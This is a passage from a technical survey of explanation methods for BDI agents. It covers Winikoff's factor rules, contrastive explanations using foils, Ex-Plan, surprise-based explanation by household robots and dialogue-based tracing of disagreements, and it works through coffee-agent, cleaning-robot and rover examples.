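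### Desires, beliefs and valuings as factors

Winikoff and colleagues developed a general algorithm in *Why Bad Coffee?* Its output is a set of explanatory factors, which come in three main forms:

```
D:N        the agent was pursuing goal N           (desire)
B:C        the agent believed that C held          (belief)
V:M<N      the agent preferred option N to M       (valuing)
```

Winikoff later wrote the method as a set of rules. In slightly simplified notation, these are the rules for the question "why did you do X?", where T is the sequence of actions that the agent carried out:

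```
goals             { D:N         | ancest(N,X) ∧ ¬isOr(N) }
preconditions     { B:filter(A) | A = X, or A comes before X in T }
path conditions   { B:cond(N)   | N = X ∨ ancest(N,X) }
excluded options  { B:¬cond(M)  | isOne(P) ∧ sib(P,X,N,M) ∧ ¬held(M) }
preferences       { V:M<N       | isOne(P) ∧ sib(P,X,N,M) ∧ held(M) }
```

The explanation is the union of these five sets. If X isn't in T, the answer is simply "I didn't."

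`ancest(N,X)` means that N is above X in the tree. The explainer reports every goal above the action except choices, because the option the agent took is more informative ("I want coffee from the office" rather than "I want coffee"). This works when the option is itself a goal. But using foam is an action directly below the choice `extinguish_fire`, so the explainer would skip that goal and report only `handle_incident`, the same poor result as before. A builder could avoid this by putting the action under a one-step goal such as `extinguish_with_foam`.

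**Preconditions.** The agent could not have carried out X unless X's precondition held, and it could not have reached X unless the preconditions of the earlier actions held. The explainer reports all of these, except for conditions that the agent brought about itself:

```
filter(A) = pre(A) \ { c | an earlier step in T, which must
                           come before A, achieves c }
```

The backslash means "without". Getting coffee at the shop requires being at the shop, but the agent met this condition by going there, so the explainer leaves it out. The filter applies only when a `seq` goal forces the order of the two steps. If the steps just happened to occur in that order, the condition stays in the explanation.

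`cond(N)` is the adoption condition of node N. To explain an action, the explainer reports its path conditions, which are the adoption conditions of the action and of every goal above it in the tree.

**Excluded options and preferences.** These rules cover the branches that the patterns do not. `sib(P,X,N,M)` means that P has two children: N, which is X or leads to X, and M, which the agent did not take. `held(M)` means that M's condition held when the agent reached the choice, or that M has no condition. At a `one` choice, each rejected option therefore produces a factor. The explainer reports that the option's condition failed or, if it held, that the agent preferred the option it took.

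The other two types of choice produce fewer factors, and neither produces a preference. For `sone`, where the agent takes the first usable option, the explainer reports only the failed conditions of earlier options. For `xone`, it reports nothing about the other options, because the condition of the chosen one already implies that theirs failed.

### Why the coffee agent fetched its own card

This is the coffee agent's tree, with the adoption conditions included:

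```
have_coffee                                         (one)
    get_kitchen_coffee     if staff_card_available  (seq)
        get_staff_card                              (one)
            get_own_card       if own_card
            get_others_card    if colleague_available
        goto(kitchen)
        get_coffee(kitchen)
    get_office_coffee      if ann_in_office         (seq)
        goto(office)
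        get_pod
        get_coffee(office)
    get_shop_coffee        if have_money            (seq)
        goto(shop)
        pay(shop)
        get_coffee(shop)
```

Suppose the agent fetches its own staff card, goes to the kitchen and gets coffee there. It could have borrowed a colleague's card, and it had money for the shop, but Ann was out. Someone asks why it fetched its own card.

| Rule | What the explainer finds | New factors |
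|---|---|---|
| Goals | Three goals above the action, of which `get_staff_card` and `have_coffee` are choices | `D:get_kitchen_coffee` |
| Preconditions | No earlier actions; fetching its own card requires the agent to have one | `B:own_card` |
| Path conditions | `own_card` again, and the condition for kitchen coffee | `B:staff_card_available` |
| Excluded options | The office, because Ann was out | `B:¬ann_in_office` |
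| Preferences | The colleague's card and the shop were both available | `V:get_others_card<get_own_card`, `V:get_shop_coffee<get_kitchen_coffee` |

The result is a set of six factors, since `own_card` counts only once. In English, the agent wanted kitchen coffee, it had its own card, a staff card was available, Ann was not in her office, the agent preferred its own card to a colleague's, and it preferred the kitchen to the shop. A plain walk up the tree would have found three goals and two beliefs. The algorithm drops two of those goals and adds three factors about options that the agent didn't take. Six factors is a lot for a question about a card, but if the questioner names an alternative, such as the colleague's card, the explainer can leave most of them out.

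If someone asks instead why the agent got coffee in the kitchen, the 2021 and 2026 versions of the method give different answers. Under Winikoff's rules, the explainer looks for preferences only at choices above the action, so it doesn't report the choice between the two cards, which is in a neighbouring branch. The version in *Why Bad Coffee?* works down from the top of the tree and also explains the choices in any branch the agent worked through earlier. It would add that the agent preferred its own card, although this hardly explains why it got coffee.

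*Why Bad Coffee?* also has two kinds of factor that Winikoff's rules leave out. One describes preparation. If an earlier action achieves something that a later action requires, and the later action must come afterwards, the agent can explain that it did the first so that it could do the second. For example, it fetches a coffee pod so that it can use the machine in Ann's office. Gnext gives similar answers, but it depends only on the order of the steps, whereas this factor requires one step to make the other possible. For the staff card, the agent could answer that it needed a card to get coffee in the kitchen, which seems a natural explanation but isn't among the six factors.

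The other kind of factor deals with failure. Suppose Jo decides on office coffee, but Ann leaves for a meeting before he reaches her office. The action that needs Ann fails, and so does the sequence it belongs to. Jo then returns to the choice above that sequence and tries another option, going to the shop. The explainer ignores the failed branch when it applies the other rules, and adds a factor for the failed attempt. Jo then answers that he had money, prefers good coffee to bad, and had tried and failed to get coffee from the office.

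### Where valuings come from

Under Winikoff's rules, the explainer infers a preference from the choice itself. If the shop was available and the agent went to the kitchen, the explainer concludes that the agent preferred the kitchen. It would produce the same factor even if the interpreter had picked a usable plan at random. Builders should therefore use `one` only where the agent compares its options.

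Even when the agent did compare them, a bare preference can be puzzling. The kitchen has the worst coffee of the three, and Jo cares about quality more than anything else. To explain such a choice, the explainer has to know what the agent compared. Winikoff and colleagues therefore annotate each option with the quality of the coffee, its cost and its distance from where the agent is:

| Option | Quality | Cost | Distance |
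|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | Bad | None | Depends on the starting point |
| Office | Good | None | Depends on the starting point |
| Shop | Very good | High | Depends on the starting point |

With these annotations and a ranking of the three attributes, the program can explain a preference. If the agent goes to the kitchen when it could have gone to the shop, it can answer that it accepted poorer coffee because the kitchen was cheaper and closer, even though quality ranks first.

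Winikoff and colleagues also give the program's full answer for an agent that starts near the shop and is asked why it paid there. The answer has four parts: it had money, the shop has the best coffee and quality matters most, it had to pay to get the coffee, and it wanted coffee from the shop. If the builder ranks quality and price equally and distance below them, only the second part changes, to say that the shop was better than the other two places on quality and distance.

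The annotations build on earlier work on how agents choose plans. In *No Pizza for You*, Cranefield, Winikoff and colleagues (2017) observe that programmers often settle the choice in advance, by ordering the plans in a file or building in a criterion such as time or resources. This works for an agent with one type of task, but a companion robot for an elderly person has many unrelated tasks, so Cranefield and colleagues want it to choose plans according to its user's values.

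In their example, the robot has to provide a meal. Toast is cheap and sustainable but very unhealthy, a frozen meal is the healthiest option, and pizza is what the user wants most. The robot can order the pizza from a local company or from a cheaper but less sustainable multinational. The programmer annotates each plan with its effect on the user's values. Ordering from the multinational, for example, raises the satisfaction of desire by 20.

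Each value has a fixed target and a current level of satisfaction, which falls over time if nothing promotes the value. How much a value matters at a given moment depends on how far its satisfaction is below the target and how relevant the value is to the current goal. The robot then compares the plans using a weighted sum.

In a simplified example with made-up numbers, pizza scores 20 for desire and −10 for health, while the frozen meal scores 0 and 15. If the user hasn't had anything she likes for days, desire might have a weight of 2 and health a weight of 1. Pizza then gets 2 × 20 − 10 = 30 points and the frozen meal gets 15, so the robot orders pizza. The next day, desire is close to its target and its weight has dropped to 0.5. Pizza now gets 0.5 × 20 − 10 = 0 points and the frozen meal still gets 15.

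The robot's preference has reversed, although its options and their annotations are the same. To explain on Tuesday why it chose pizza on Monday, the robot needs the weights it used on Monday. The log therefore has to store them, much as the SARL log stores the rating of each coffee plan.

Cranefield and colleagues expect values to make explanations simpler, because a few stable values can account for decisions in very different situations. For example, concern for health can affect both what someone eats and whether she walks or drives to the shop. They argue that a user who knows the robot's values can predict what it will do. The changing weights make this harder, because the user would also have to know how well each value is currently satisfied.

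### Reasons with a time attached

`held(M)` means that a condition held when the agent reached a choice, which assumes that the agent reaches each choice only once. The assumption fails for recursive goals such as the cleaning robot's `check(slots)`, where a condition can hold in one round and not in the next. It also fails for an agent with no recursive goals if the agent does a task twice. For example, Ann may be out when the coffee agent goes for coffee in the morning and in when it goes again in the afternoon.

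The explainer in *AgentSpeaX*, by Winikoff and colleagues, avoids this by using plan instances instead of the nodes of a fixed tree. Every factor has a time. In the table below, the agent selected plan P, which contains step x, at time s and did x at time t, where s ≤ t.

| Factor | When the explainer adds it |
|---|---|
| `D:(G, s)` | The agent selected P in order to achieve goal G |
| `B:(context(P), s)` | P's context condition held at time s |
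| `B:(not context(Q), s)` | Q is another plan for the same goal, and its context condition did not hold at time s |
| `V:(Q<P, s)` | P and Q were both usable at time s, and the agent preferred P |
| `B:(C, t)` | C is what remains of x's own precondition after removing whatever earlier steps had secured |

A plan contains a step if the step is in its body or in the body of a plan for one of its subgoals, at any depth. The first four rules therefore apply at every level between the step and the main goal.

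The rules closely resemble those for trees, with two plans for the same goal taking the place of two options in a choice. However, the explainer now considers only the precondition of x, not those of earlier actions. It also reports a preference only if the agent has a preference relation between the two plans, and no longer infers one from the choice. This relation may come from priorities the designer set or from a comparison like the one for meals. An interpreter that picked plans at random would have no such relation, so the explainer would not report a preference.

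A standard Jason agent has no preferences to report unless its programmer supplies them, because Jason takes the first usable plan. The general rule in *AgentSpeaX* allows the order of plans to count as a preference, but for Jason, Winikoff and colleagues treat every choice as a `sone`. Suppose again that the coffee agent has money, a staff card is available, Ann is out, and the agent goes to the shop. Besides its goal, it can give these reasons for choosing the shop plan:

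| How the agent selects a plan | Reasons it can give |
|---|---|
| It compares all usable plans | It had money, Ann was out, and it preferred the shop to the kitchen |
| It takes the first usable plan, in the order office, shop, kitchen | It had money and Ann was out |
| It takes the first usable plan, in the order shop, office, kitchen | It had money |

All three agents behave the same way on this occasion. The shortest answer is accurate, because Ann's absence made no difference to an agent whose first plan was to go to the shop. But it may not satisfy a listener who wants to know why the agent didn't get the free coffee in the kitchen.

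### Why the cleaning robot picked up the garbage

Winikoff and colleagues tested the rules on the cleaning robot. Its log begins with four steps: it moves to the next location at time 1, picks up garbage at time 2, moves towards the disposal point at time 3 and drops the garbage at time 4. Asked why the robot picked up the garbage at time 2, the explainer prints eight lines. They are rearranged here in the order in which the robot made its decisions:

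| Output | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `desire checkslot_rec@1` | At time 1 the robot was checking locations, using the plan that moves on and checks again |
| `ccond not(garbage(r1))@1` | It could use that plan because it believed there was no garbage where it was |
| `desire checkslot_base@2` | At time 2 it was still checking locations, but used the other plan |
| `ccond garbage(r1)@2` | It could use this plan because it believed there was garbage |
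| `ncond not(garbage(r1))@2` | It could not use the first plan again, because that plan requires there to be no garbage |
| `desire carry_to@2` | It wanted to carry the garbage to the disposal point |
| `desire take@2` | To do so, it wanted to take the garbage |
| `desire ensure_pick_rec@2` | It wanted to make sure that it had picked the garbage up |

`ccond` marks a context condition that held, and `ncond` marks the condition of a plan that the robot could not use.

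The first two lines explain something that happened before the robot found any garbage. They are in the answer because the explainer searches for plans that contain the action. The plan instance from time 1 ends with the goal `check(slots)` at time 2. The robot's plan for that goal leads through subgoals to picking up the garbage, so both instances contain the action.

Some of the output is redundant, because if there was garbage at time 2, the condition that there was none must have failed. Under the tree rules, a builder could mark the choice as `xone` and the explainer would leave out the line about the failed condition, but the Jason version treats every choice as a `sone`. Two lines are also hard to read because the prototype prints plan labels where a listener would expect goals. `checkslot_rec` and `checkslot_base` are both plans for the goal `check(slots)`.

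The output doesn't contain a valuing. Earlier in the same paper, Winikoff and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot explaining that it preferred taking the garbage to the bin over continuing to explore. The robot in the case study could not give this explanation. One of its plans requires garbage and the other requires that there is none, so it never has both available to compare.

### What the explainer assumes

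The rules use the conditions that each step requires and achieves, but Jason programmers don't normally declare these. Winikoff and colleagues recover some of them from the program. A plan can include a test, written `?c`, which succeeds only if the agent believes c. The explainer treats this as an action with the precondition c. It treats adding a belief as an action that achieves the belief, deleting one as an action that achieves its absence, and replacing one as a deletion followed by an addition. For other actions, it uses only the preconditions and effects that somebody has supplied, and if there are none, it produces no factors about them.

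The explainer also assumes that steps have unique names and that every variable in the log has a value, so it never has to work out which location a general plan referred to.

Winikoff and colleagues state that these assumptions can make an explanation less detailed or add unnecessary factors, but cannot make it wrong. However, their procedure for filtering preconditions seems to allow a false factor when a precondition offers alternatives. Suppose the kitchen machine accepts either a card or a code, so its precondition is `have_card or know_code`, and the agent has already fetched a card. The procedure removes from each alternative whatever earlier steps have secured. Nothing is left of `have_card`, so the procedure discards that alternative and returns `know_code`. The explainer then reports that the agent believed it knew the code, even if it had no such belief. The procedure could avoid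 this by stopping as soon as earlier steps have fully secured one alternative, since nothing would be left to explain.

The explainer does not yet support several features of Jason. Many Jason plans respond to a change in the agent's beliefs instead of a new goal. To explain an action in such a plan, the explainer would have to trace the belief change back to the earlier action that caused it, which it does not yet do. It also cannot infer an action's effects automatically or handle actions whose outcomes depend partly on chance.

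The prototype computes the factors automatically, but someone must first translate the log into Prolog by hand. It outputs only a list of factors. *Why Bad Coffee?* includes an algorithm for turning factors into English, but Winikoff and colleagues wrote the English explanation for the cleaning robot themselves.

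## Why this action rather than another

When someone asks the coffee agent why it fetched its own staff card, the agent gives six factors. The questioner can narrow the question by naming an alternative, as in "Why did you fetch your own card rather than a colleague's?" This is a contrastive question, which has the form "why X rather than F?", where X (the fact) is what the agent did and F (the foil) is what it didn't do.

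Winikoff points out that a contrastive question is about an action the agent took and mentions the alternative only for comparison. The agent can therefore answer it from its task structure and log. A counterfactual question, such as "what would you have done if Ann had been in?", changes the situation, so the agent would have to work out how it would have acted on different beliefs.

### What people usually mean by "why"

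In his review *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Tim Miller argues that people usually have a foil in mind even when they only ask "why X?" They tend to ask about things they didn't expect, and the foil is what they expected instead.

Whether an answer is good depends on the foil. Miller's example is "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the foil is leaving the door closed, but a bad one if the foil is turning on the air conditioning, because being hot is a reason for doing either. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (Krarup, Krivic and colleagues, 2021) retells a story about the bank robber Willie Sutton. When someone asked him why he robbed banks, he said that was where the money was. His answer explains why he robbed banks rather than other places, but not why he robbed them rather than leaving them alone.

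A foil also makes a question easier to answer. *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) uses a condition from the philosopher Peter Lipton: the answer must cite a cause of the fact, and that cause must have no counterpart in the history of the foil. Suppose the coffee agent went to the shop, which requires money, rather than to Ann's office, which requires Ann to be there. The agent had money, and Ann was out. The explanation can leave out the agent's wish for coffee, because the agent would have had it either way.

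Miller reports that Van Bouwel and Weber disagree that every why-question has a foil. They make an exception for plain questions of fact, which people ask out of curiosity and which call for an unbroken chain of causes, but they accept that people usually ask contrastive questions about unexpected events.

Krarup and colleagues showed 15 people videos of automatically generated plans in three settings. The participants asked 168 questions, 157 of them beginning with "why", and the researchers classified 151 of the 168 (90 per cent) as contrastive. However, 75 of these asked why a plan contained a certain action, which the researchers interpreted as "rather than not containing it". Lipton argued that explaining why something happened rather than didn't happen amounts to giving all its causes, so this contrast hardly narrows the question. The other 76, a little under half of all the questions,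 had a more specific contrast.

### The foil as a filter

Jasinski, Morveli-Espinoza and Tacla (2023), in *Towards Generating P-Contrastive Explanations for Goal Selection in Extended-BDI Agents*, had already studied contrasts between the goals an agent might select. Winikoff extended the idea to actions. His method uses the foil F, the action the agent didn't take, to filter the full explanation. The agent still explains why it did X, but leaves out whatever doesn't help to explain why it didn't do F.

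| Factors | Full explanation | Explanation with a foil |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | Every goal above X, except choices | Only those that are not also above F |
| Preconditions | Those of X and of all earlier actions | Only those of X |
| Path conditions | Those of X and of every goal above it | Those of X and of goals that are not also above F |
| Excluded options and preferences | From every choice above X | From choices that are not also above F, and from the closest common ancestor |

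A goal above both actions can't explain the choice between them. The agent wanted kitchen coffee whether it used its own card or a colleague's. Conditions on the part of the tree that X and F share can't explain the choice either.

Winikoff uses the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of conversation to argue that the agent needn't justify actions that came before the one it is asked about. Someone who asks about X, and not about anything earlier, implies that X was the first action she didn't expect. This seems reasonable if she watched from the start, but less so if she has just arrived.

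The closest common ancestor is the lowest node in the tree that is above both X and F. It is an exception to the rule about shared nodes because it is where the agent's path to X separated from the path to F. If the filter removed this node too, the explanation would lose the factors that compare the two. In slightly simplified notation, where `ca(N,X,F)` means that N is the closest common ancestor, the two tests are:

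```
for goals and path conditions:
    ancest(N,X) ∧ ¬ancest(N,F)
for excluded options and preferences:
    (ancest(N,X) ∧ ¬ancest(N,F)) ∨ ca(N,X,F)
```

For the two staff cards, the closest common ancestor is `get_staff_card`. The filter treats the six factors as follows:

| Factor | Result | Why |
|---|---|---|
| `D:get_kitchen_coffee` | Removed | This goal is above both cards |
| `B:staff_card_available` | Removed | It is the condition of that shared goal |
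| `B:¬ann_in_office` | Removed | It comes from the choice of where to get coffee, which is higher up |
| `V:get_shop_coffee<get_kitchen_coffee` | Removed | It comes from the same higher choice |
| `B:own_card` | Kept | It is a condition of the action itself |
| `V:get_others_card<get_own_card` | Kept | It comes from the closest common ancestor |

The agent can now answer that it had its own card and preferred it to a colleague's.

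How much the filter shortens the explanation depends on the foil. Suppose the colleague asks instead why the agent fetched its card rather than going to the shop. The closest common ancestor is `have_coffee`, at the top of the tree, and the rules keep all six factors. These include Ann being out, which has no bearing on the choice between kitchen and shop. That factor stays because, at a `one` choice, the rules keep the factors for every option the agent didn't take, not just for the foil. In *AgentSpeaX*, Winikoff and colleagues informally describe the filter as keeping only factors about alternatives relevant to the foil. That would exclude the factor about Ann, but they refer to Winikoff's rules for the details.

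The rules are stricter for `sone`, where the agent takes the first usable option. Suppose the order is office, kitchen, shop, and someone asks why the agent went to the shop rather than the kitchen. The explainer reports why the kitchen was unavailable. It omits why the office was unavailable because the office came before both, so its unavailability can't explain why the agent chose the shop over the kitchen.

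### When nobody names a foil

If the question is just "why X?", Winikoff considers every foil (alternative to X) that the listener might have in mind. The explainer omits a factor only if it would do so for every foil, so the answer is the union of the explanations for each one. It therefore covers whichever of these foils the listener has in mind, but may be longer than she needs.

A valid foil F is, roughly, an action the agent didn't do but could have done instead of X. Checking this properly would mean exploring the agent's possible runs, so Winikoff uses a simpler test on the tree. The closest common ancestor of X and F must be a choice, and each must be a possible first action on its own branch. When the agent fetches its own card, the valid foils are fetching a colleague's card, going to Ann's office and going to the shop. Paying at the shop isn't valid because the agent would have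 to go there first.

For the staff card, the union still contains all six factors, because one of the valid foils, going to the shop, keeps all six. The agent can give the two-factor answer only if it knows that the listener was thinking of a colleague's card.

Another awkward result of the definition is that `goto(kitchen)` has no valid foils, because the agent has to fetch a card before it goes to the kitchen, so going there is never a first action. Taken literally, the definition then gives an empty union, and the agent has no explanation to give. *AgentSpeaX* avoids this by making the foil optional in the message that requests an explanation. If the sender leaves it out, the explainer returns the full explanation.

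### How much shorter the answers get

Winikoff measured the saving on 1,000 random trees, in which choices alternate with sets of steps. Below the top level, each node was equally likely to be an action or a goal with two to five children, down to a maximum depth of five. He kept only trees with at least 20 nodes. These settings come from Broekens and colleagues' tree for making pancakes, which has 22 nodes, 14 of them actions.

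For every action in a tree, the program constructed a run that reached it. At each choice, it took the branch that led to the action and decided which other options had been usable. For `one`, it decided at random; for `xone`, it treated all the others as unusable; and for `sone`, it treated the earlier ones as unusable. It then counted the factors in the full explanation and in the contrastive explanation for each valid foil.

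Once the full explanation had more than about 10 factors, the median length of the contrastive explanation stayed roughly constant, so the difference in length grew as full explanations got longer. Contrastive explanations were also much shorter than full ones on two trees from a programming competition, one for controlling an elevator and one for logistics.

The saving is probably larger in the random trees than it would be in realistic ones. The generator gives each action its own precondition but no effects, so no action brings about the precondition of a later one. The full explanation therefore contains a precondition for every action so far, and a foil removes all of them except the last. In a realistic tree, the full explanation would already be shorter, because it leaves out conditions that the agent brought about itself.

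### Ex-Plan: looking for the event that ruled out the foil

Davies and Esfandiari (2026), in *Ex-Plan*, answer the same type of question without a goal-plan tree. They use the agent's AgentSpeak plans and a linear log of belief changes, goals, plan selections and actions. Their main example is a household robot that orders beer online when its owner asks for one. The owner wants to know why it didn't get a beer from the fridge. Simplified, the two relevant plans are:

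```
+!has(beer) : at(fridge) & not in_fridge(beer)
    <- order(beer).
+!has(beer) : at(fridge) & in_fridge(beer) & not holding(beer)
    <- open(fridge); get(beer); !has(beer).
```

Ex-Plan first finds the plan that produced the action, here the one for ordering. It then searches the plan library for plans that contain the foil, `get(beer)`. If it finds several, it takes the one whose trigger and context condition are most similar to the actual plan's, on the assumption that the user is thinking of the alternative closest to what happened.

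Next, it compares what the two plans require. Pre(π) is the set containing the trigger of plan π and the conditions in its context:

```
Δ = Pre(foil plan) \ Pre(actual plan)
```

Davies and Esfandiari report a single difference, that there must be beer in the fridge. By the formula, Δ should also contain `not holding(beer)`, but adding it would not change the answer. In the last step, Ex-Plan takes each condition in Δ and searches backwards from the moment the agent selected its plan to find the latest event that left the condition unsatisfied. The robot wasn't holding a beer, so no event had made `not holding(beer)` fail. For the beer in the fridge, Ex-Plan finds the entry in the eighth reasoning cycle where the robot stopped believing there was any. It returns this event, the selection of the ordering plan and the order itself.

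Davies and Esfandiari tried two more scenarios. In one, a cleaning robot skips the dining room and cleans the kitchen. Ex-Plan returns two events: the robot learned of heavy foot traffic in the dining room, and it stopped believing that the dining room was next. In the other, a car turns left at a junction where it usually turns right. The event that ruled out the foil, turning right, is the removal of the car's belief that its route went right. This is close to saying that the car turned left because it was no longer going to turn right. The reason for the change, a report of heavy traffic, came earlier in the log. Ex-Plan can extend an answer backwards if the log links events to the plans that caused them, but the answer they report for the car goes back only to the change in its belief about the route.

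The three questions are about small programs, and each has an obvious turning point in the log. They show that the method can work, but not how often it would work on a larger program.

#### Where the two methods differ

Davies and Esfandiari compare their answer about the beer with Winikoff's. In their analysis, his filter leaves one factor, the belief that there was no beer in the fridge. Ex-Plan identifies the same condition and adds when it failed. The methods come apart in other cases. Suppose the coffee agent went to the shop. By their definitions, the two methods give these answers about the foil:

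| Question | Situation | Winikoff's filter | Ex-Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why not Ann's office? | Ann was in earlier but left | Ann was out | The event when the agent noticed that she had left |
| Why not Ann's office? | The agent never believed that Ann was in | Ann was out | No event to report |
| Why not the kitchen? | Both plans were usable, and the agent compared them | It preferred the shop | No event to report |
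| Why not the kitchen? | Both plans were usable, and the shop came first in the file | Nothing about the kitchen | No event to report |

Ex-Plan depends on something having changed, so it can't explain a foil that was impossible from the beginning or one that was possible all along. Davies and Esfandiari acknowledge the second limitation, and say that the log would have to record why the agent selected one usable plan over another. They also treat the two plans as alternatives at the same decision. For a more distant foil, such as going to the shop rather than fetching a card, Ex-Plan would compare a plan for getting a card with a plan for getting coffee, and the differences might mean little.

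In the last row, neither method explains why the agent passed over the kitchen, but Winikoff's 2017 debugging method does. Asked "why didn't you do F?", the agent gives one of three answers: the plan containing F wasn't usable, the plan was tried but failed before reaching F, or the plan was never tried because an earlier one succeeded. Here the agent would reply that it never tried the kitchen plan because the shop plan worked, which a programmer would find useful.

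### Foils that don't fit

A contrastive explanation can mislead when the agent assumes the wrong foil. In one of Winikoff's scenarios, a robot is cooking a pancake and flips it with a spatula when the first side is ready. If the foil is tossing the pancake, the program produces the explanation "I did this because I have a spatula." This is a good answer for someone who expected a toss, but it doesn't help someone who wondered why the robot flipped the pancake just then, because the filter has removed the fact that the first side was ready. Winikoff suggests that this is why the people in his experiment preferred the full explanation in this case.

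The listener's foil here is waiting. Winikoff's definition of a valid foil doesn't cover this, because it includes only other actions that the agent could have chosen. Yet 24 of the 168 questions in Krarup and colleagues' study were about timing, either when an action took place or whether it came before another.

Winikoff advises having users state the foil. When they don't, Miller suggests inferring it from what would normally happen, or even from the listener's gaze and gestures. Similarity may also help identify the foil. *Contrastive Explanation* gives the example that people are more likely to ask why a bird is a crow rather than a magpie than why it is a crow rather than an emu. Davies and Esfandiari propose offering the user other plans that were relevant at the time, but haven't built this.

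A listener can also name a foil that the agent has no plan for. Suppose a colleague asks the coffee agent why it fetched its card rather than having coffee delivered. Delivery isn't in the tree, so it shares no goals with fetching the card, and Winikoff's filter removes none of the six factors. The agent would list them all without mentioning delivery. Ex-Plan would have nothing to compare, because no plan contains the foil. The 2017 debugging method comes closest to a useful reply, because it rules out the goal leading directly to a step that no relevant plan contains.

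A better answer would be "I have no plan for that", which an agent that stores its task structure as beliefs could give after searching for the foil and finding nothing. Miller imagines a similar exchange with a program that identifies spiders, insects and other arthropods in pictures. When someone asks why it didn't label an eight-legged animal an octopus, it replies that it only classifies arthropods.

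Planning programs can provide more information about an unfamiliar foil than a standard BDI agent can. Krarup et al. add the foil to the planning problem as a constraint, have the planner solve the new problem, and let the user compare the two plans. If the planner's model includes ordering a delivery, the planner can produce a plan that uses delivery, and the colleague can see whether it would take longer or cost more. A standard BDI agent has only the plans that somebody wrote for it, so it can report that delivery isn't among them but not how delivery would have turned out.

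## Fitting the explanation to the listener

An agent can learn from a foil what the listener expected it to do, but not what else she knows, why she expected that, or how much detail she can use. So it can find the right reasons and still give a poor answer. If the coffee agent tells the colleague who sent it for coffee that it went to the shop because it wanted coffee, she learns nothing. If it says that Ann was out, somebody who has just seen Ann at her desk will think the agent is faulty. A list of plan labels and context conditions may help a programmer, but it will mean little to most other people.

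### Speaking up when something looks odd

An agent that explained every action would soon annoy the people around it. Wang and colleagues surveyed people about when they want a household robot to explain itself. They then designed two algorithms for BDI robots, one to decide which actions to explain and one to choose what to say.

The 33 participants, all from academic institutions, saw a picture of a kitchen with a robot and read short scenarios, each with a household task and an action likely to seem odd. For each scenario, they rated their surprise from 1 to 5 and said whether they wanted an explanation. With each extra point of surprise, the odds of wanting an explanation rose by a factor of 3.3 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.9 to 5.6). For someone with an even chance of wanting one, an extra point would raise the chance to about 77 per cent. The regression apparently doesn't account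 for the same person giving several of the 120 answers, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

The participants also rated six explanations of each action for usefulness, from 1 to 5:

| What the explanation contained | Average rating |
|---|---|
| The contextual factors behind the action | 4.38 |
| The same factors and a redundant action | 4.06 |
| Many of the robot's current beliefs | 3.88 |
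| Many of its current intentions | 3.34 |
| A high-level goal | 1.59 |
| Only the action | 1.53 |

Participants gave goals a low rating, but these were high-level goals that they already knew, having just read what task the robot was doing. The rating therefore need not contradict Broekens and colleagues, who advise agents to mention the goal directly above an action.

The first algorithm estimates what will surprise a user. For each action a, the robot stores a set N(a) of the actions that this user expects to come next. When it adopts a plan, it goes through the plan's actions in pairs:

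```
for each pair of consecutive actions (a, b) in the plan:
    if b is not in N(a):
        mark b for explanation
        add b to N(a)
```

If the sets start empty, the robot explains each pair of actions the first time it occurs. A programmer can avoid this by entering pairs that everyone expects, such as opening a door and going through it. The robot can also keep separate sets for different users, because someone who told it to clean the kitchen expects it to drive there, but someone else in the house may not.

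As published, the loop never marks the first action in a plan, because nothing comes before it. This is a problem for the robot that drives to the dishwasher instead of the table, since driving there may well be the first step of its plan for opening the door. To mark that step, the robot would have to compare it with the last action of its previous plan. Wang and colleagues' prototype instead treats any upcoming event as unexpected if it isn't on a list of expected behaviours.

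The sets also don't take the situation into account. Once the robot has explained a pair of actions to a user, it won't explain that pair to her again, even if it has a different reason the next time or she was out of the room when it gave the explanation.

The second algorithm chooses the content. It collects the context conditions of the current plan and of the plans above it, then looks ahead for the first action that will change one of them. (The published formula includes only the plans above, but the description also includes the current plan, which the dishwasher example seems to require.) The explanation consists of these conditions and the actions up to that point. For the action `navigateTo(dishwasher)`, the important condition is `dishwasherDoor(closed)`, which `openDoor(dishwasher)` will change. The robot can therefore say that the dishwasher is closed and that it is going there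 to open it.

Most of the methods described so far explain an action by what came before it. This one also announces what the robot is about to do. The announcement helps a user who is watching, but it will be wrong if the plan fails. The method wouldn't mention that the robot can't open the door with its hands full unless a programmer had made this a context condition.

Wang and colleagues implemented both algorithms in Jason but haven't tested them on users. The survey participants rated explanations written for the questionnaire, so the high rating for contextual factors supports the design but gives little evidence of how well the algorithm identifies them.

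### Tracing a disagreement to its source

Wang and colleagues' robot has to guess what its user expects. In *Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour Through Dialogue*, Dennis and Oren (2021) instead have the user state what she expects and why, and then search for the point where her understanding of events differs from the agent's.

SimpleBDI is a minimal language in which a program is an ordered list of plans, each with a set of conditions, some belief updates and at most one action. The agent repeatedly takes in percepts, selects the first plan whose conditions hold, and executes it. It starts with no beliefs, so all its later beliefs come from percepts or plans.

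Each participant in the dialogue has a complete version of the run, with the plans, the percepts, and the beliefs and actions at each time. If one participant is the agent itself, its version is correct, and any difference is a mistake in the other's. The participants reveal their versions piece by piece, using these moves:

| Move | When a participant can make it |
|---|---|
| Ask why the agent did or didn't do an action | At the start |
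| Ask why the other participant expected the action | In reply to "why not?" |
| State that the action did or didn't happen | When a question assumes the opposite; this ends the dialogue |
| Name the plan that the agent selected | To explain an action or belief, or to dispute a plan that the other has named |
| State that the plan doesn't exist, or that another has precedence | In reply to a named plan; this ends the dialogue |
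| Ask why the agent selected a plan | In reply to a named plan |
| State that a belief held during a certain period | To justify a plan |
| State that it did not hold | To dispute that claim |
| Ask why a belief did or didn't hold | In reply to either claim |
| Report the percept that added or removed a belief | To answer that question |
| Accept a plan or a claim about a belief | When both versions agree on it |

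In their first example, a rover has to drive to a waypoint, continue to a second location and drill for a sample there. It stops at the waypoint. The human asks why it didn't do `move2`, the second leg, at time 17. The rover asks in return why she expected it to. She names the plan that she thinks it selected at time 16, and when the rover asks why it would have selected that plan, she gives the plan's three conditions:

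| Condition | The human's version | The rover's version |
|---|---|---|
| It was at the waypoint | True from time 14 | The same |
| It had the goal of moving to the location | True from time 11 | The same |
| The terrain was safe | True from time 6 | False from time 15 |

The rover accepts the first two and disputes the third. When she asks why, it reports that it perceived at time 15 that the terrain was no longer safe. The dialogue ends there because percepts come from outside the program, so nothing in the program can explain them.

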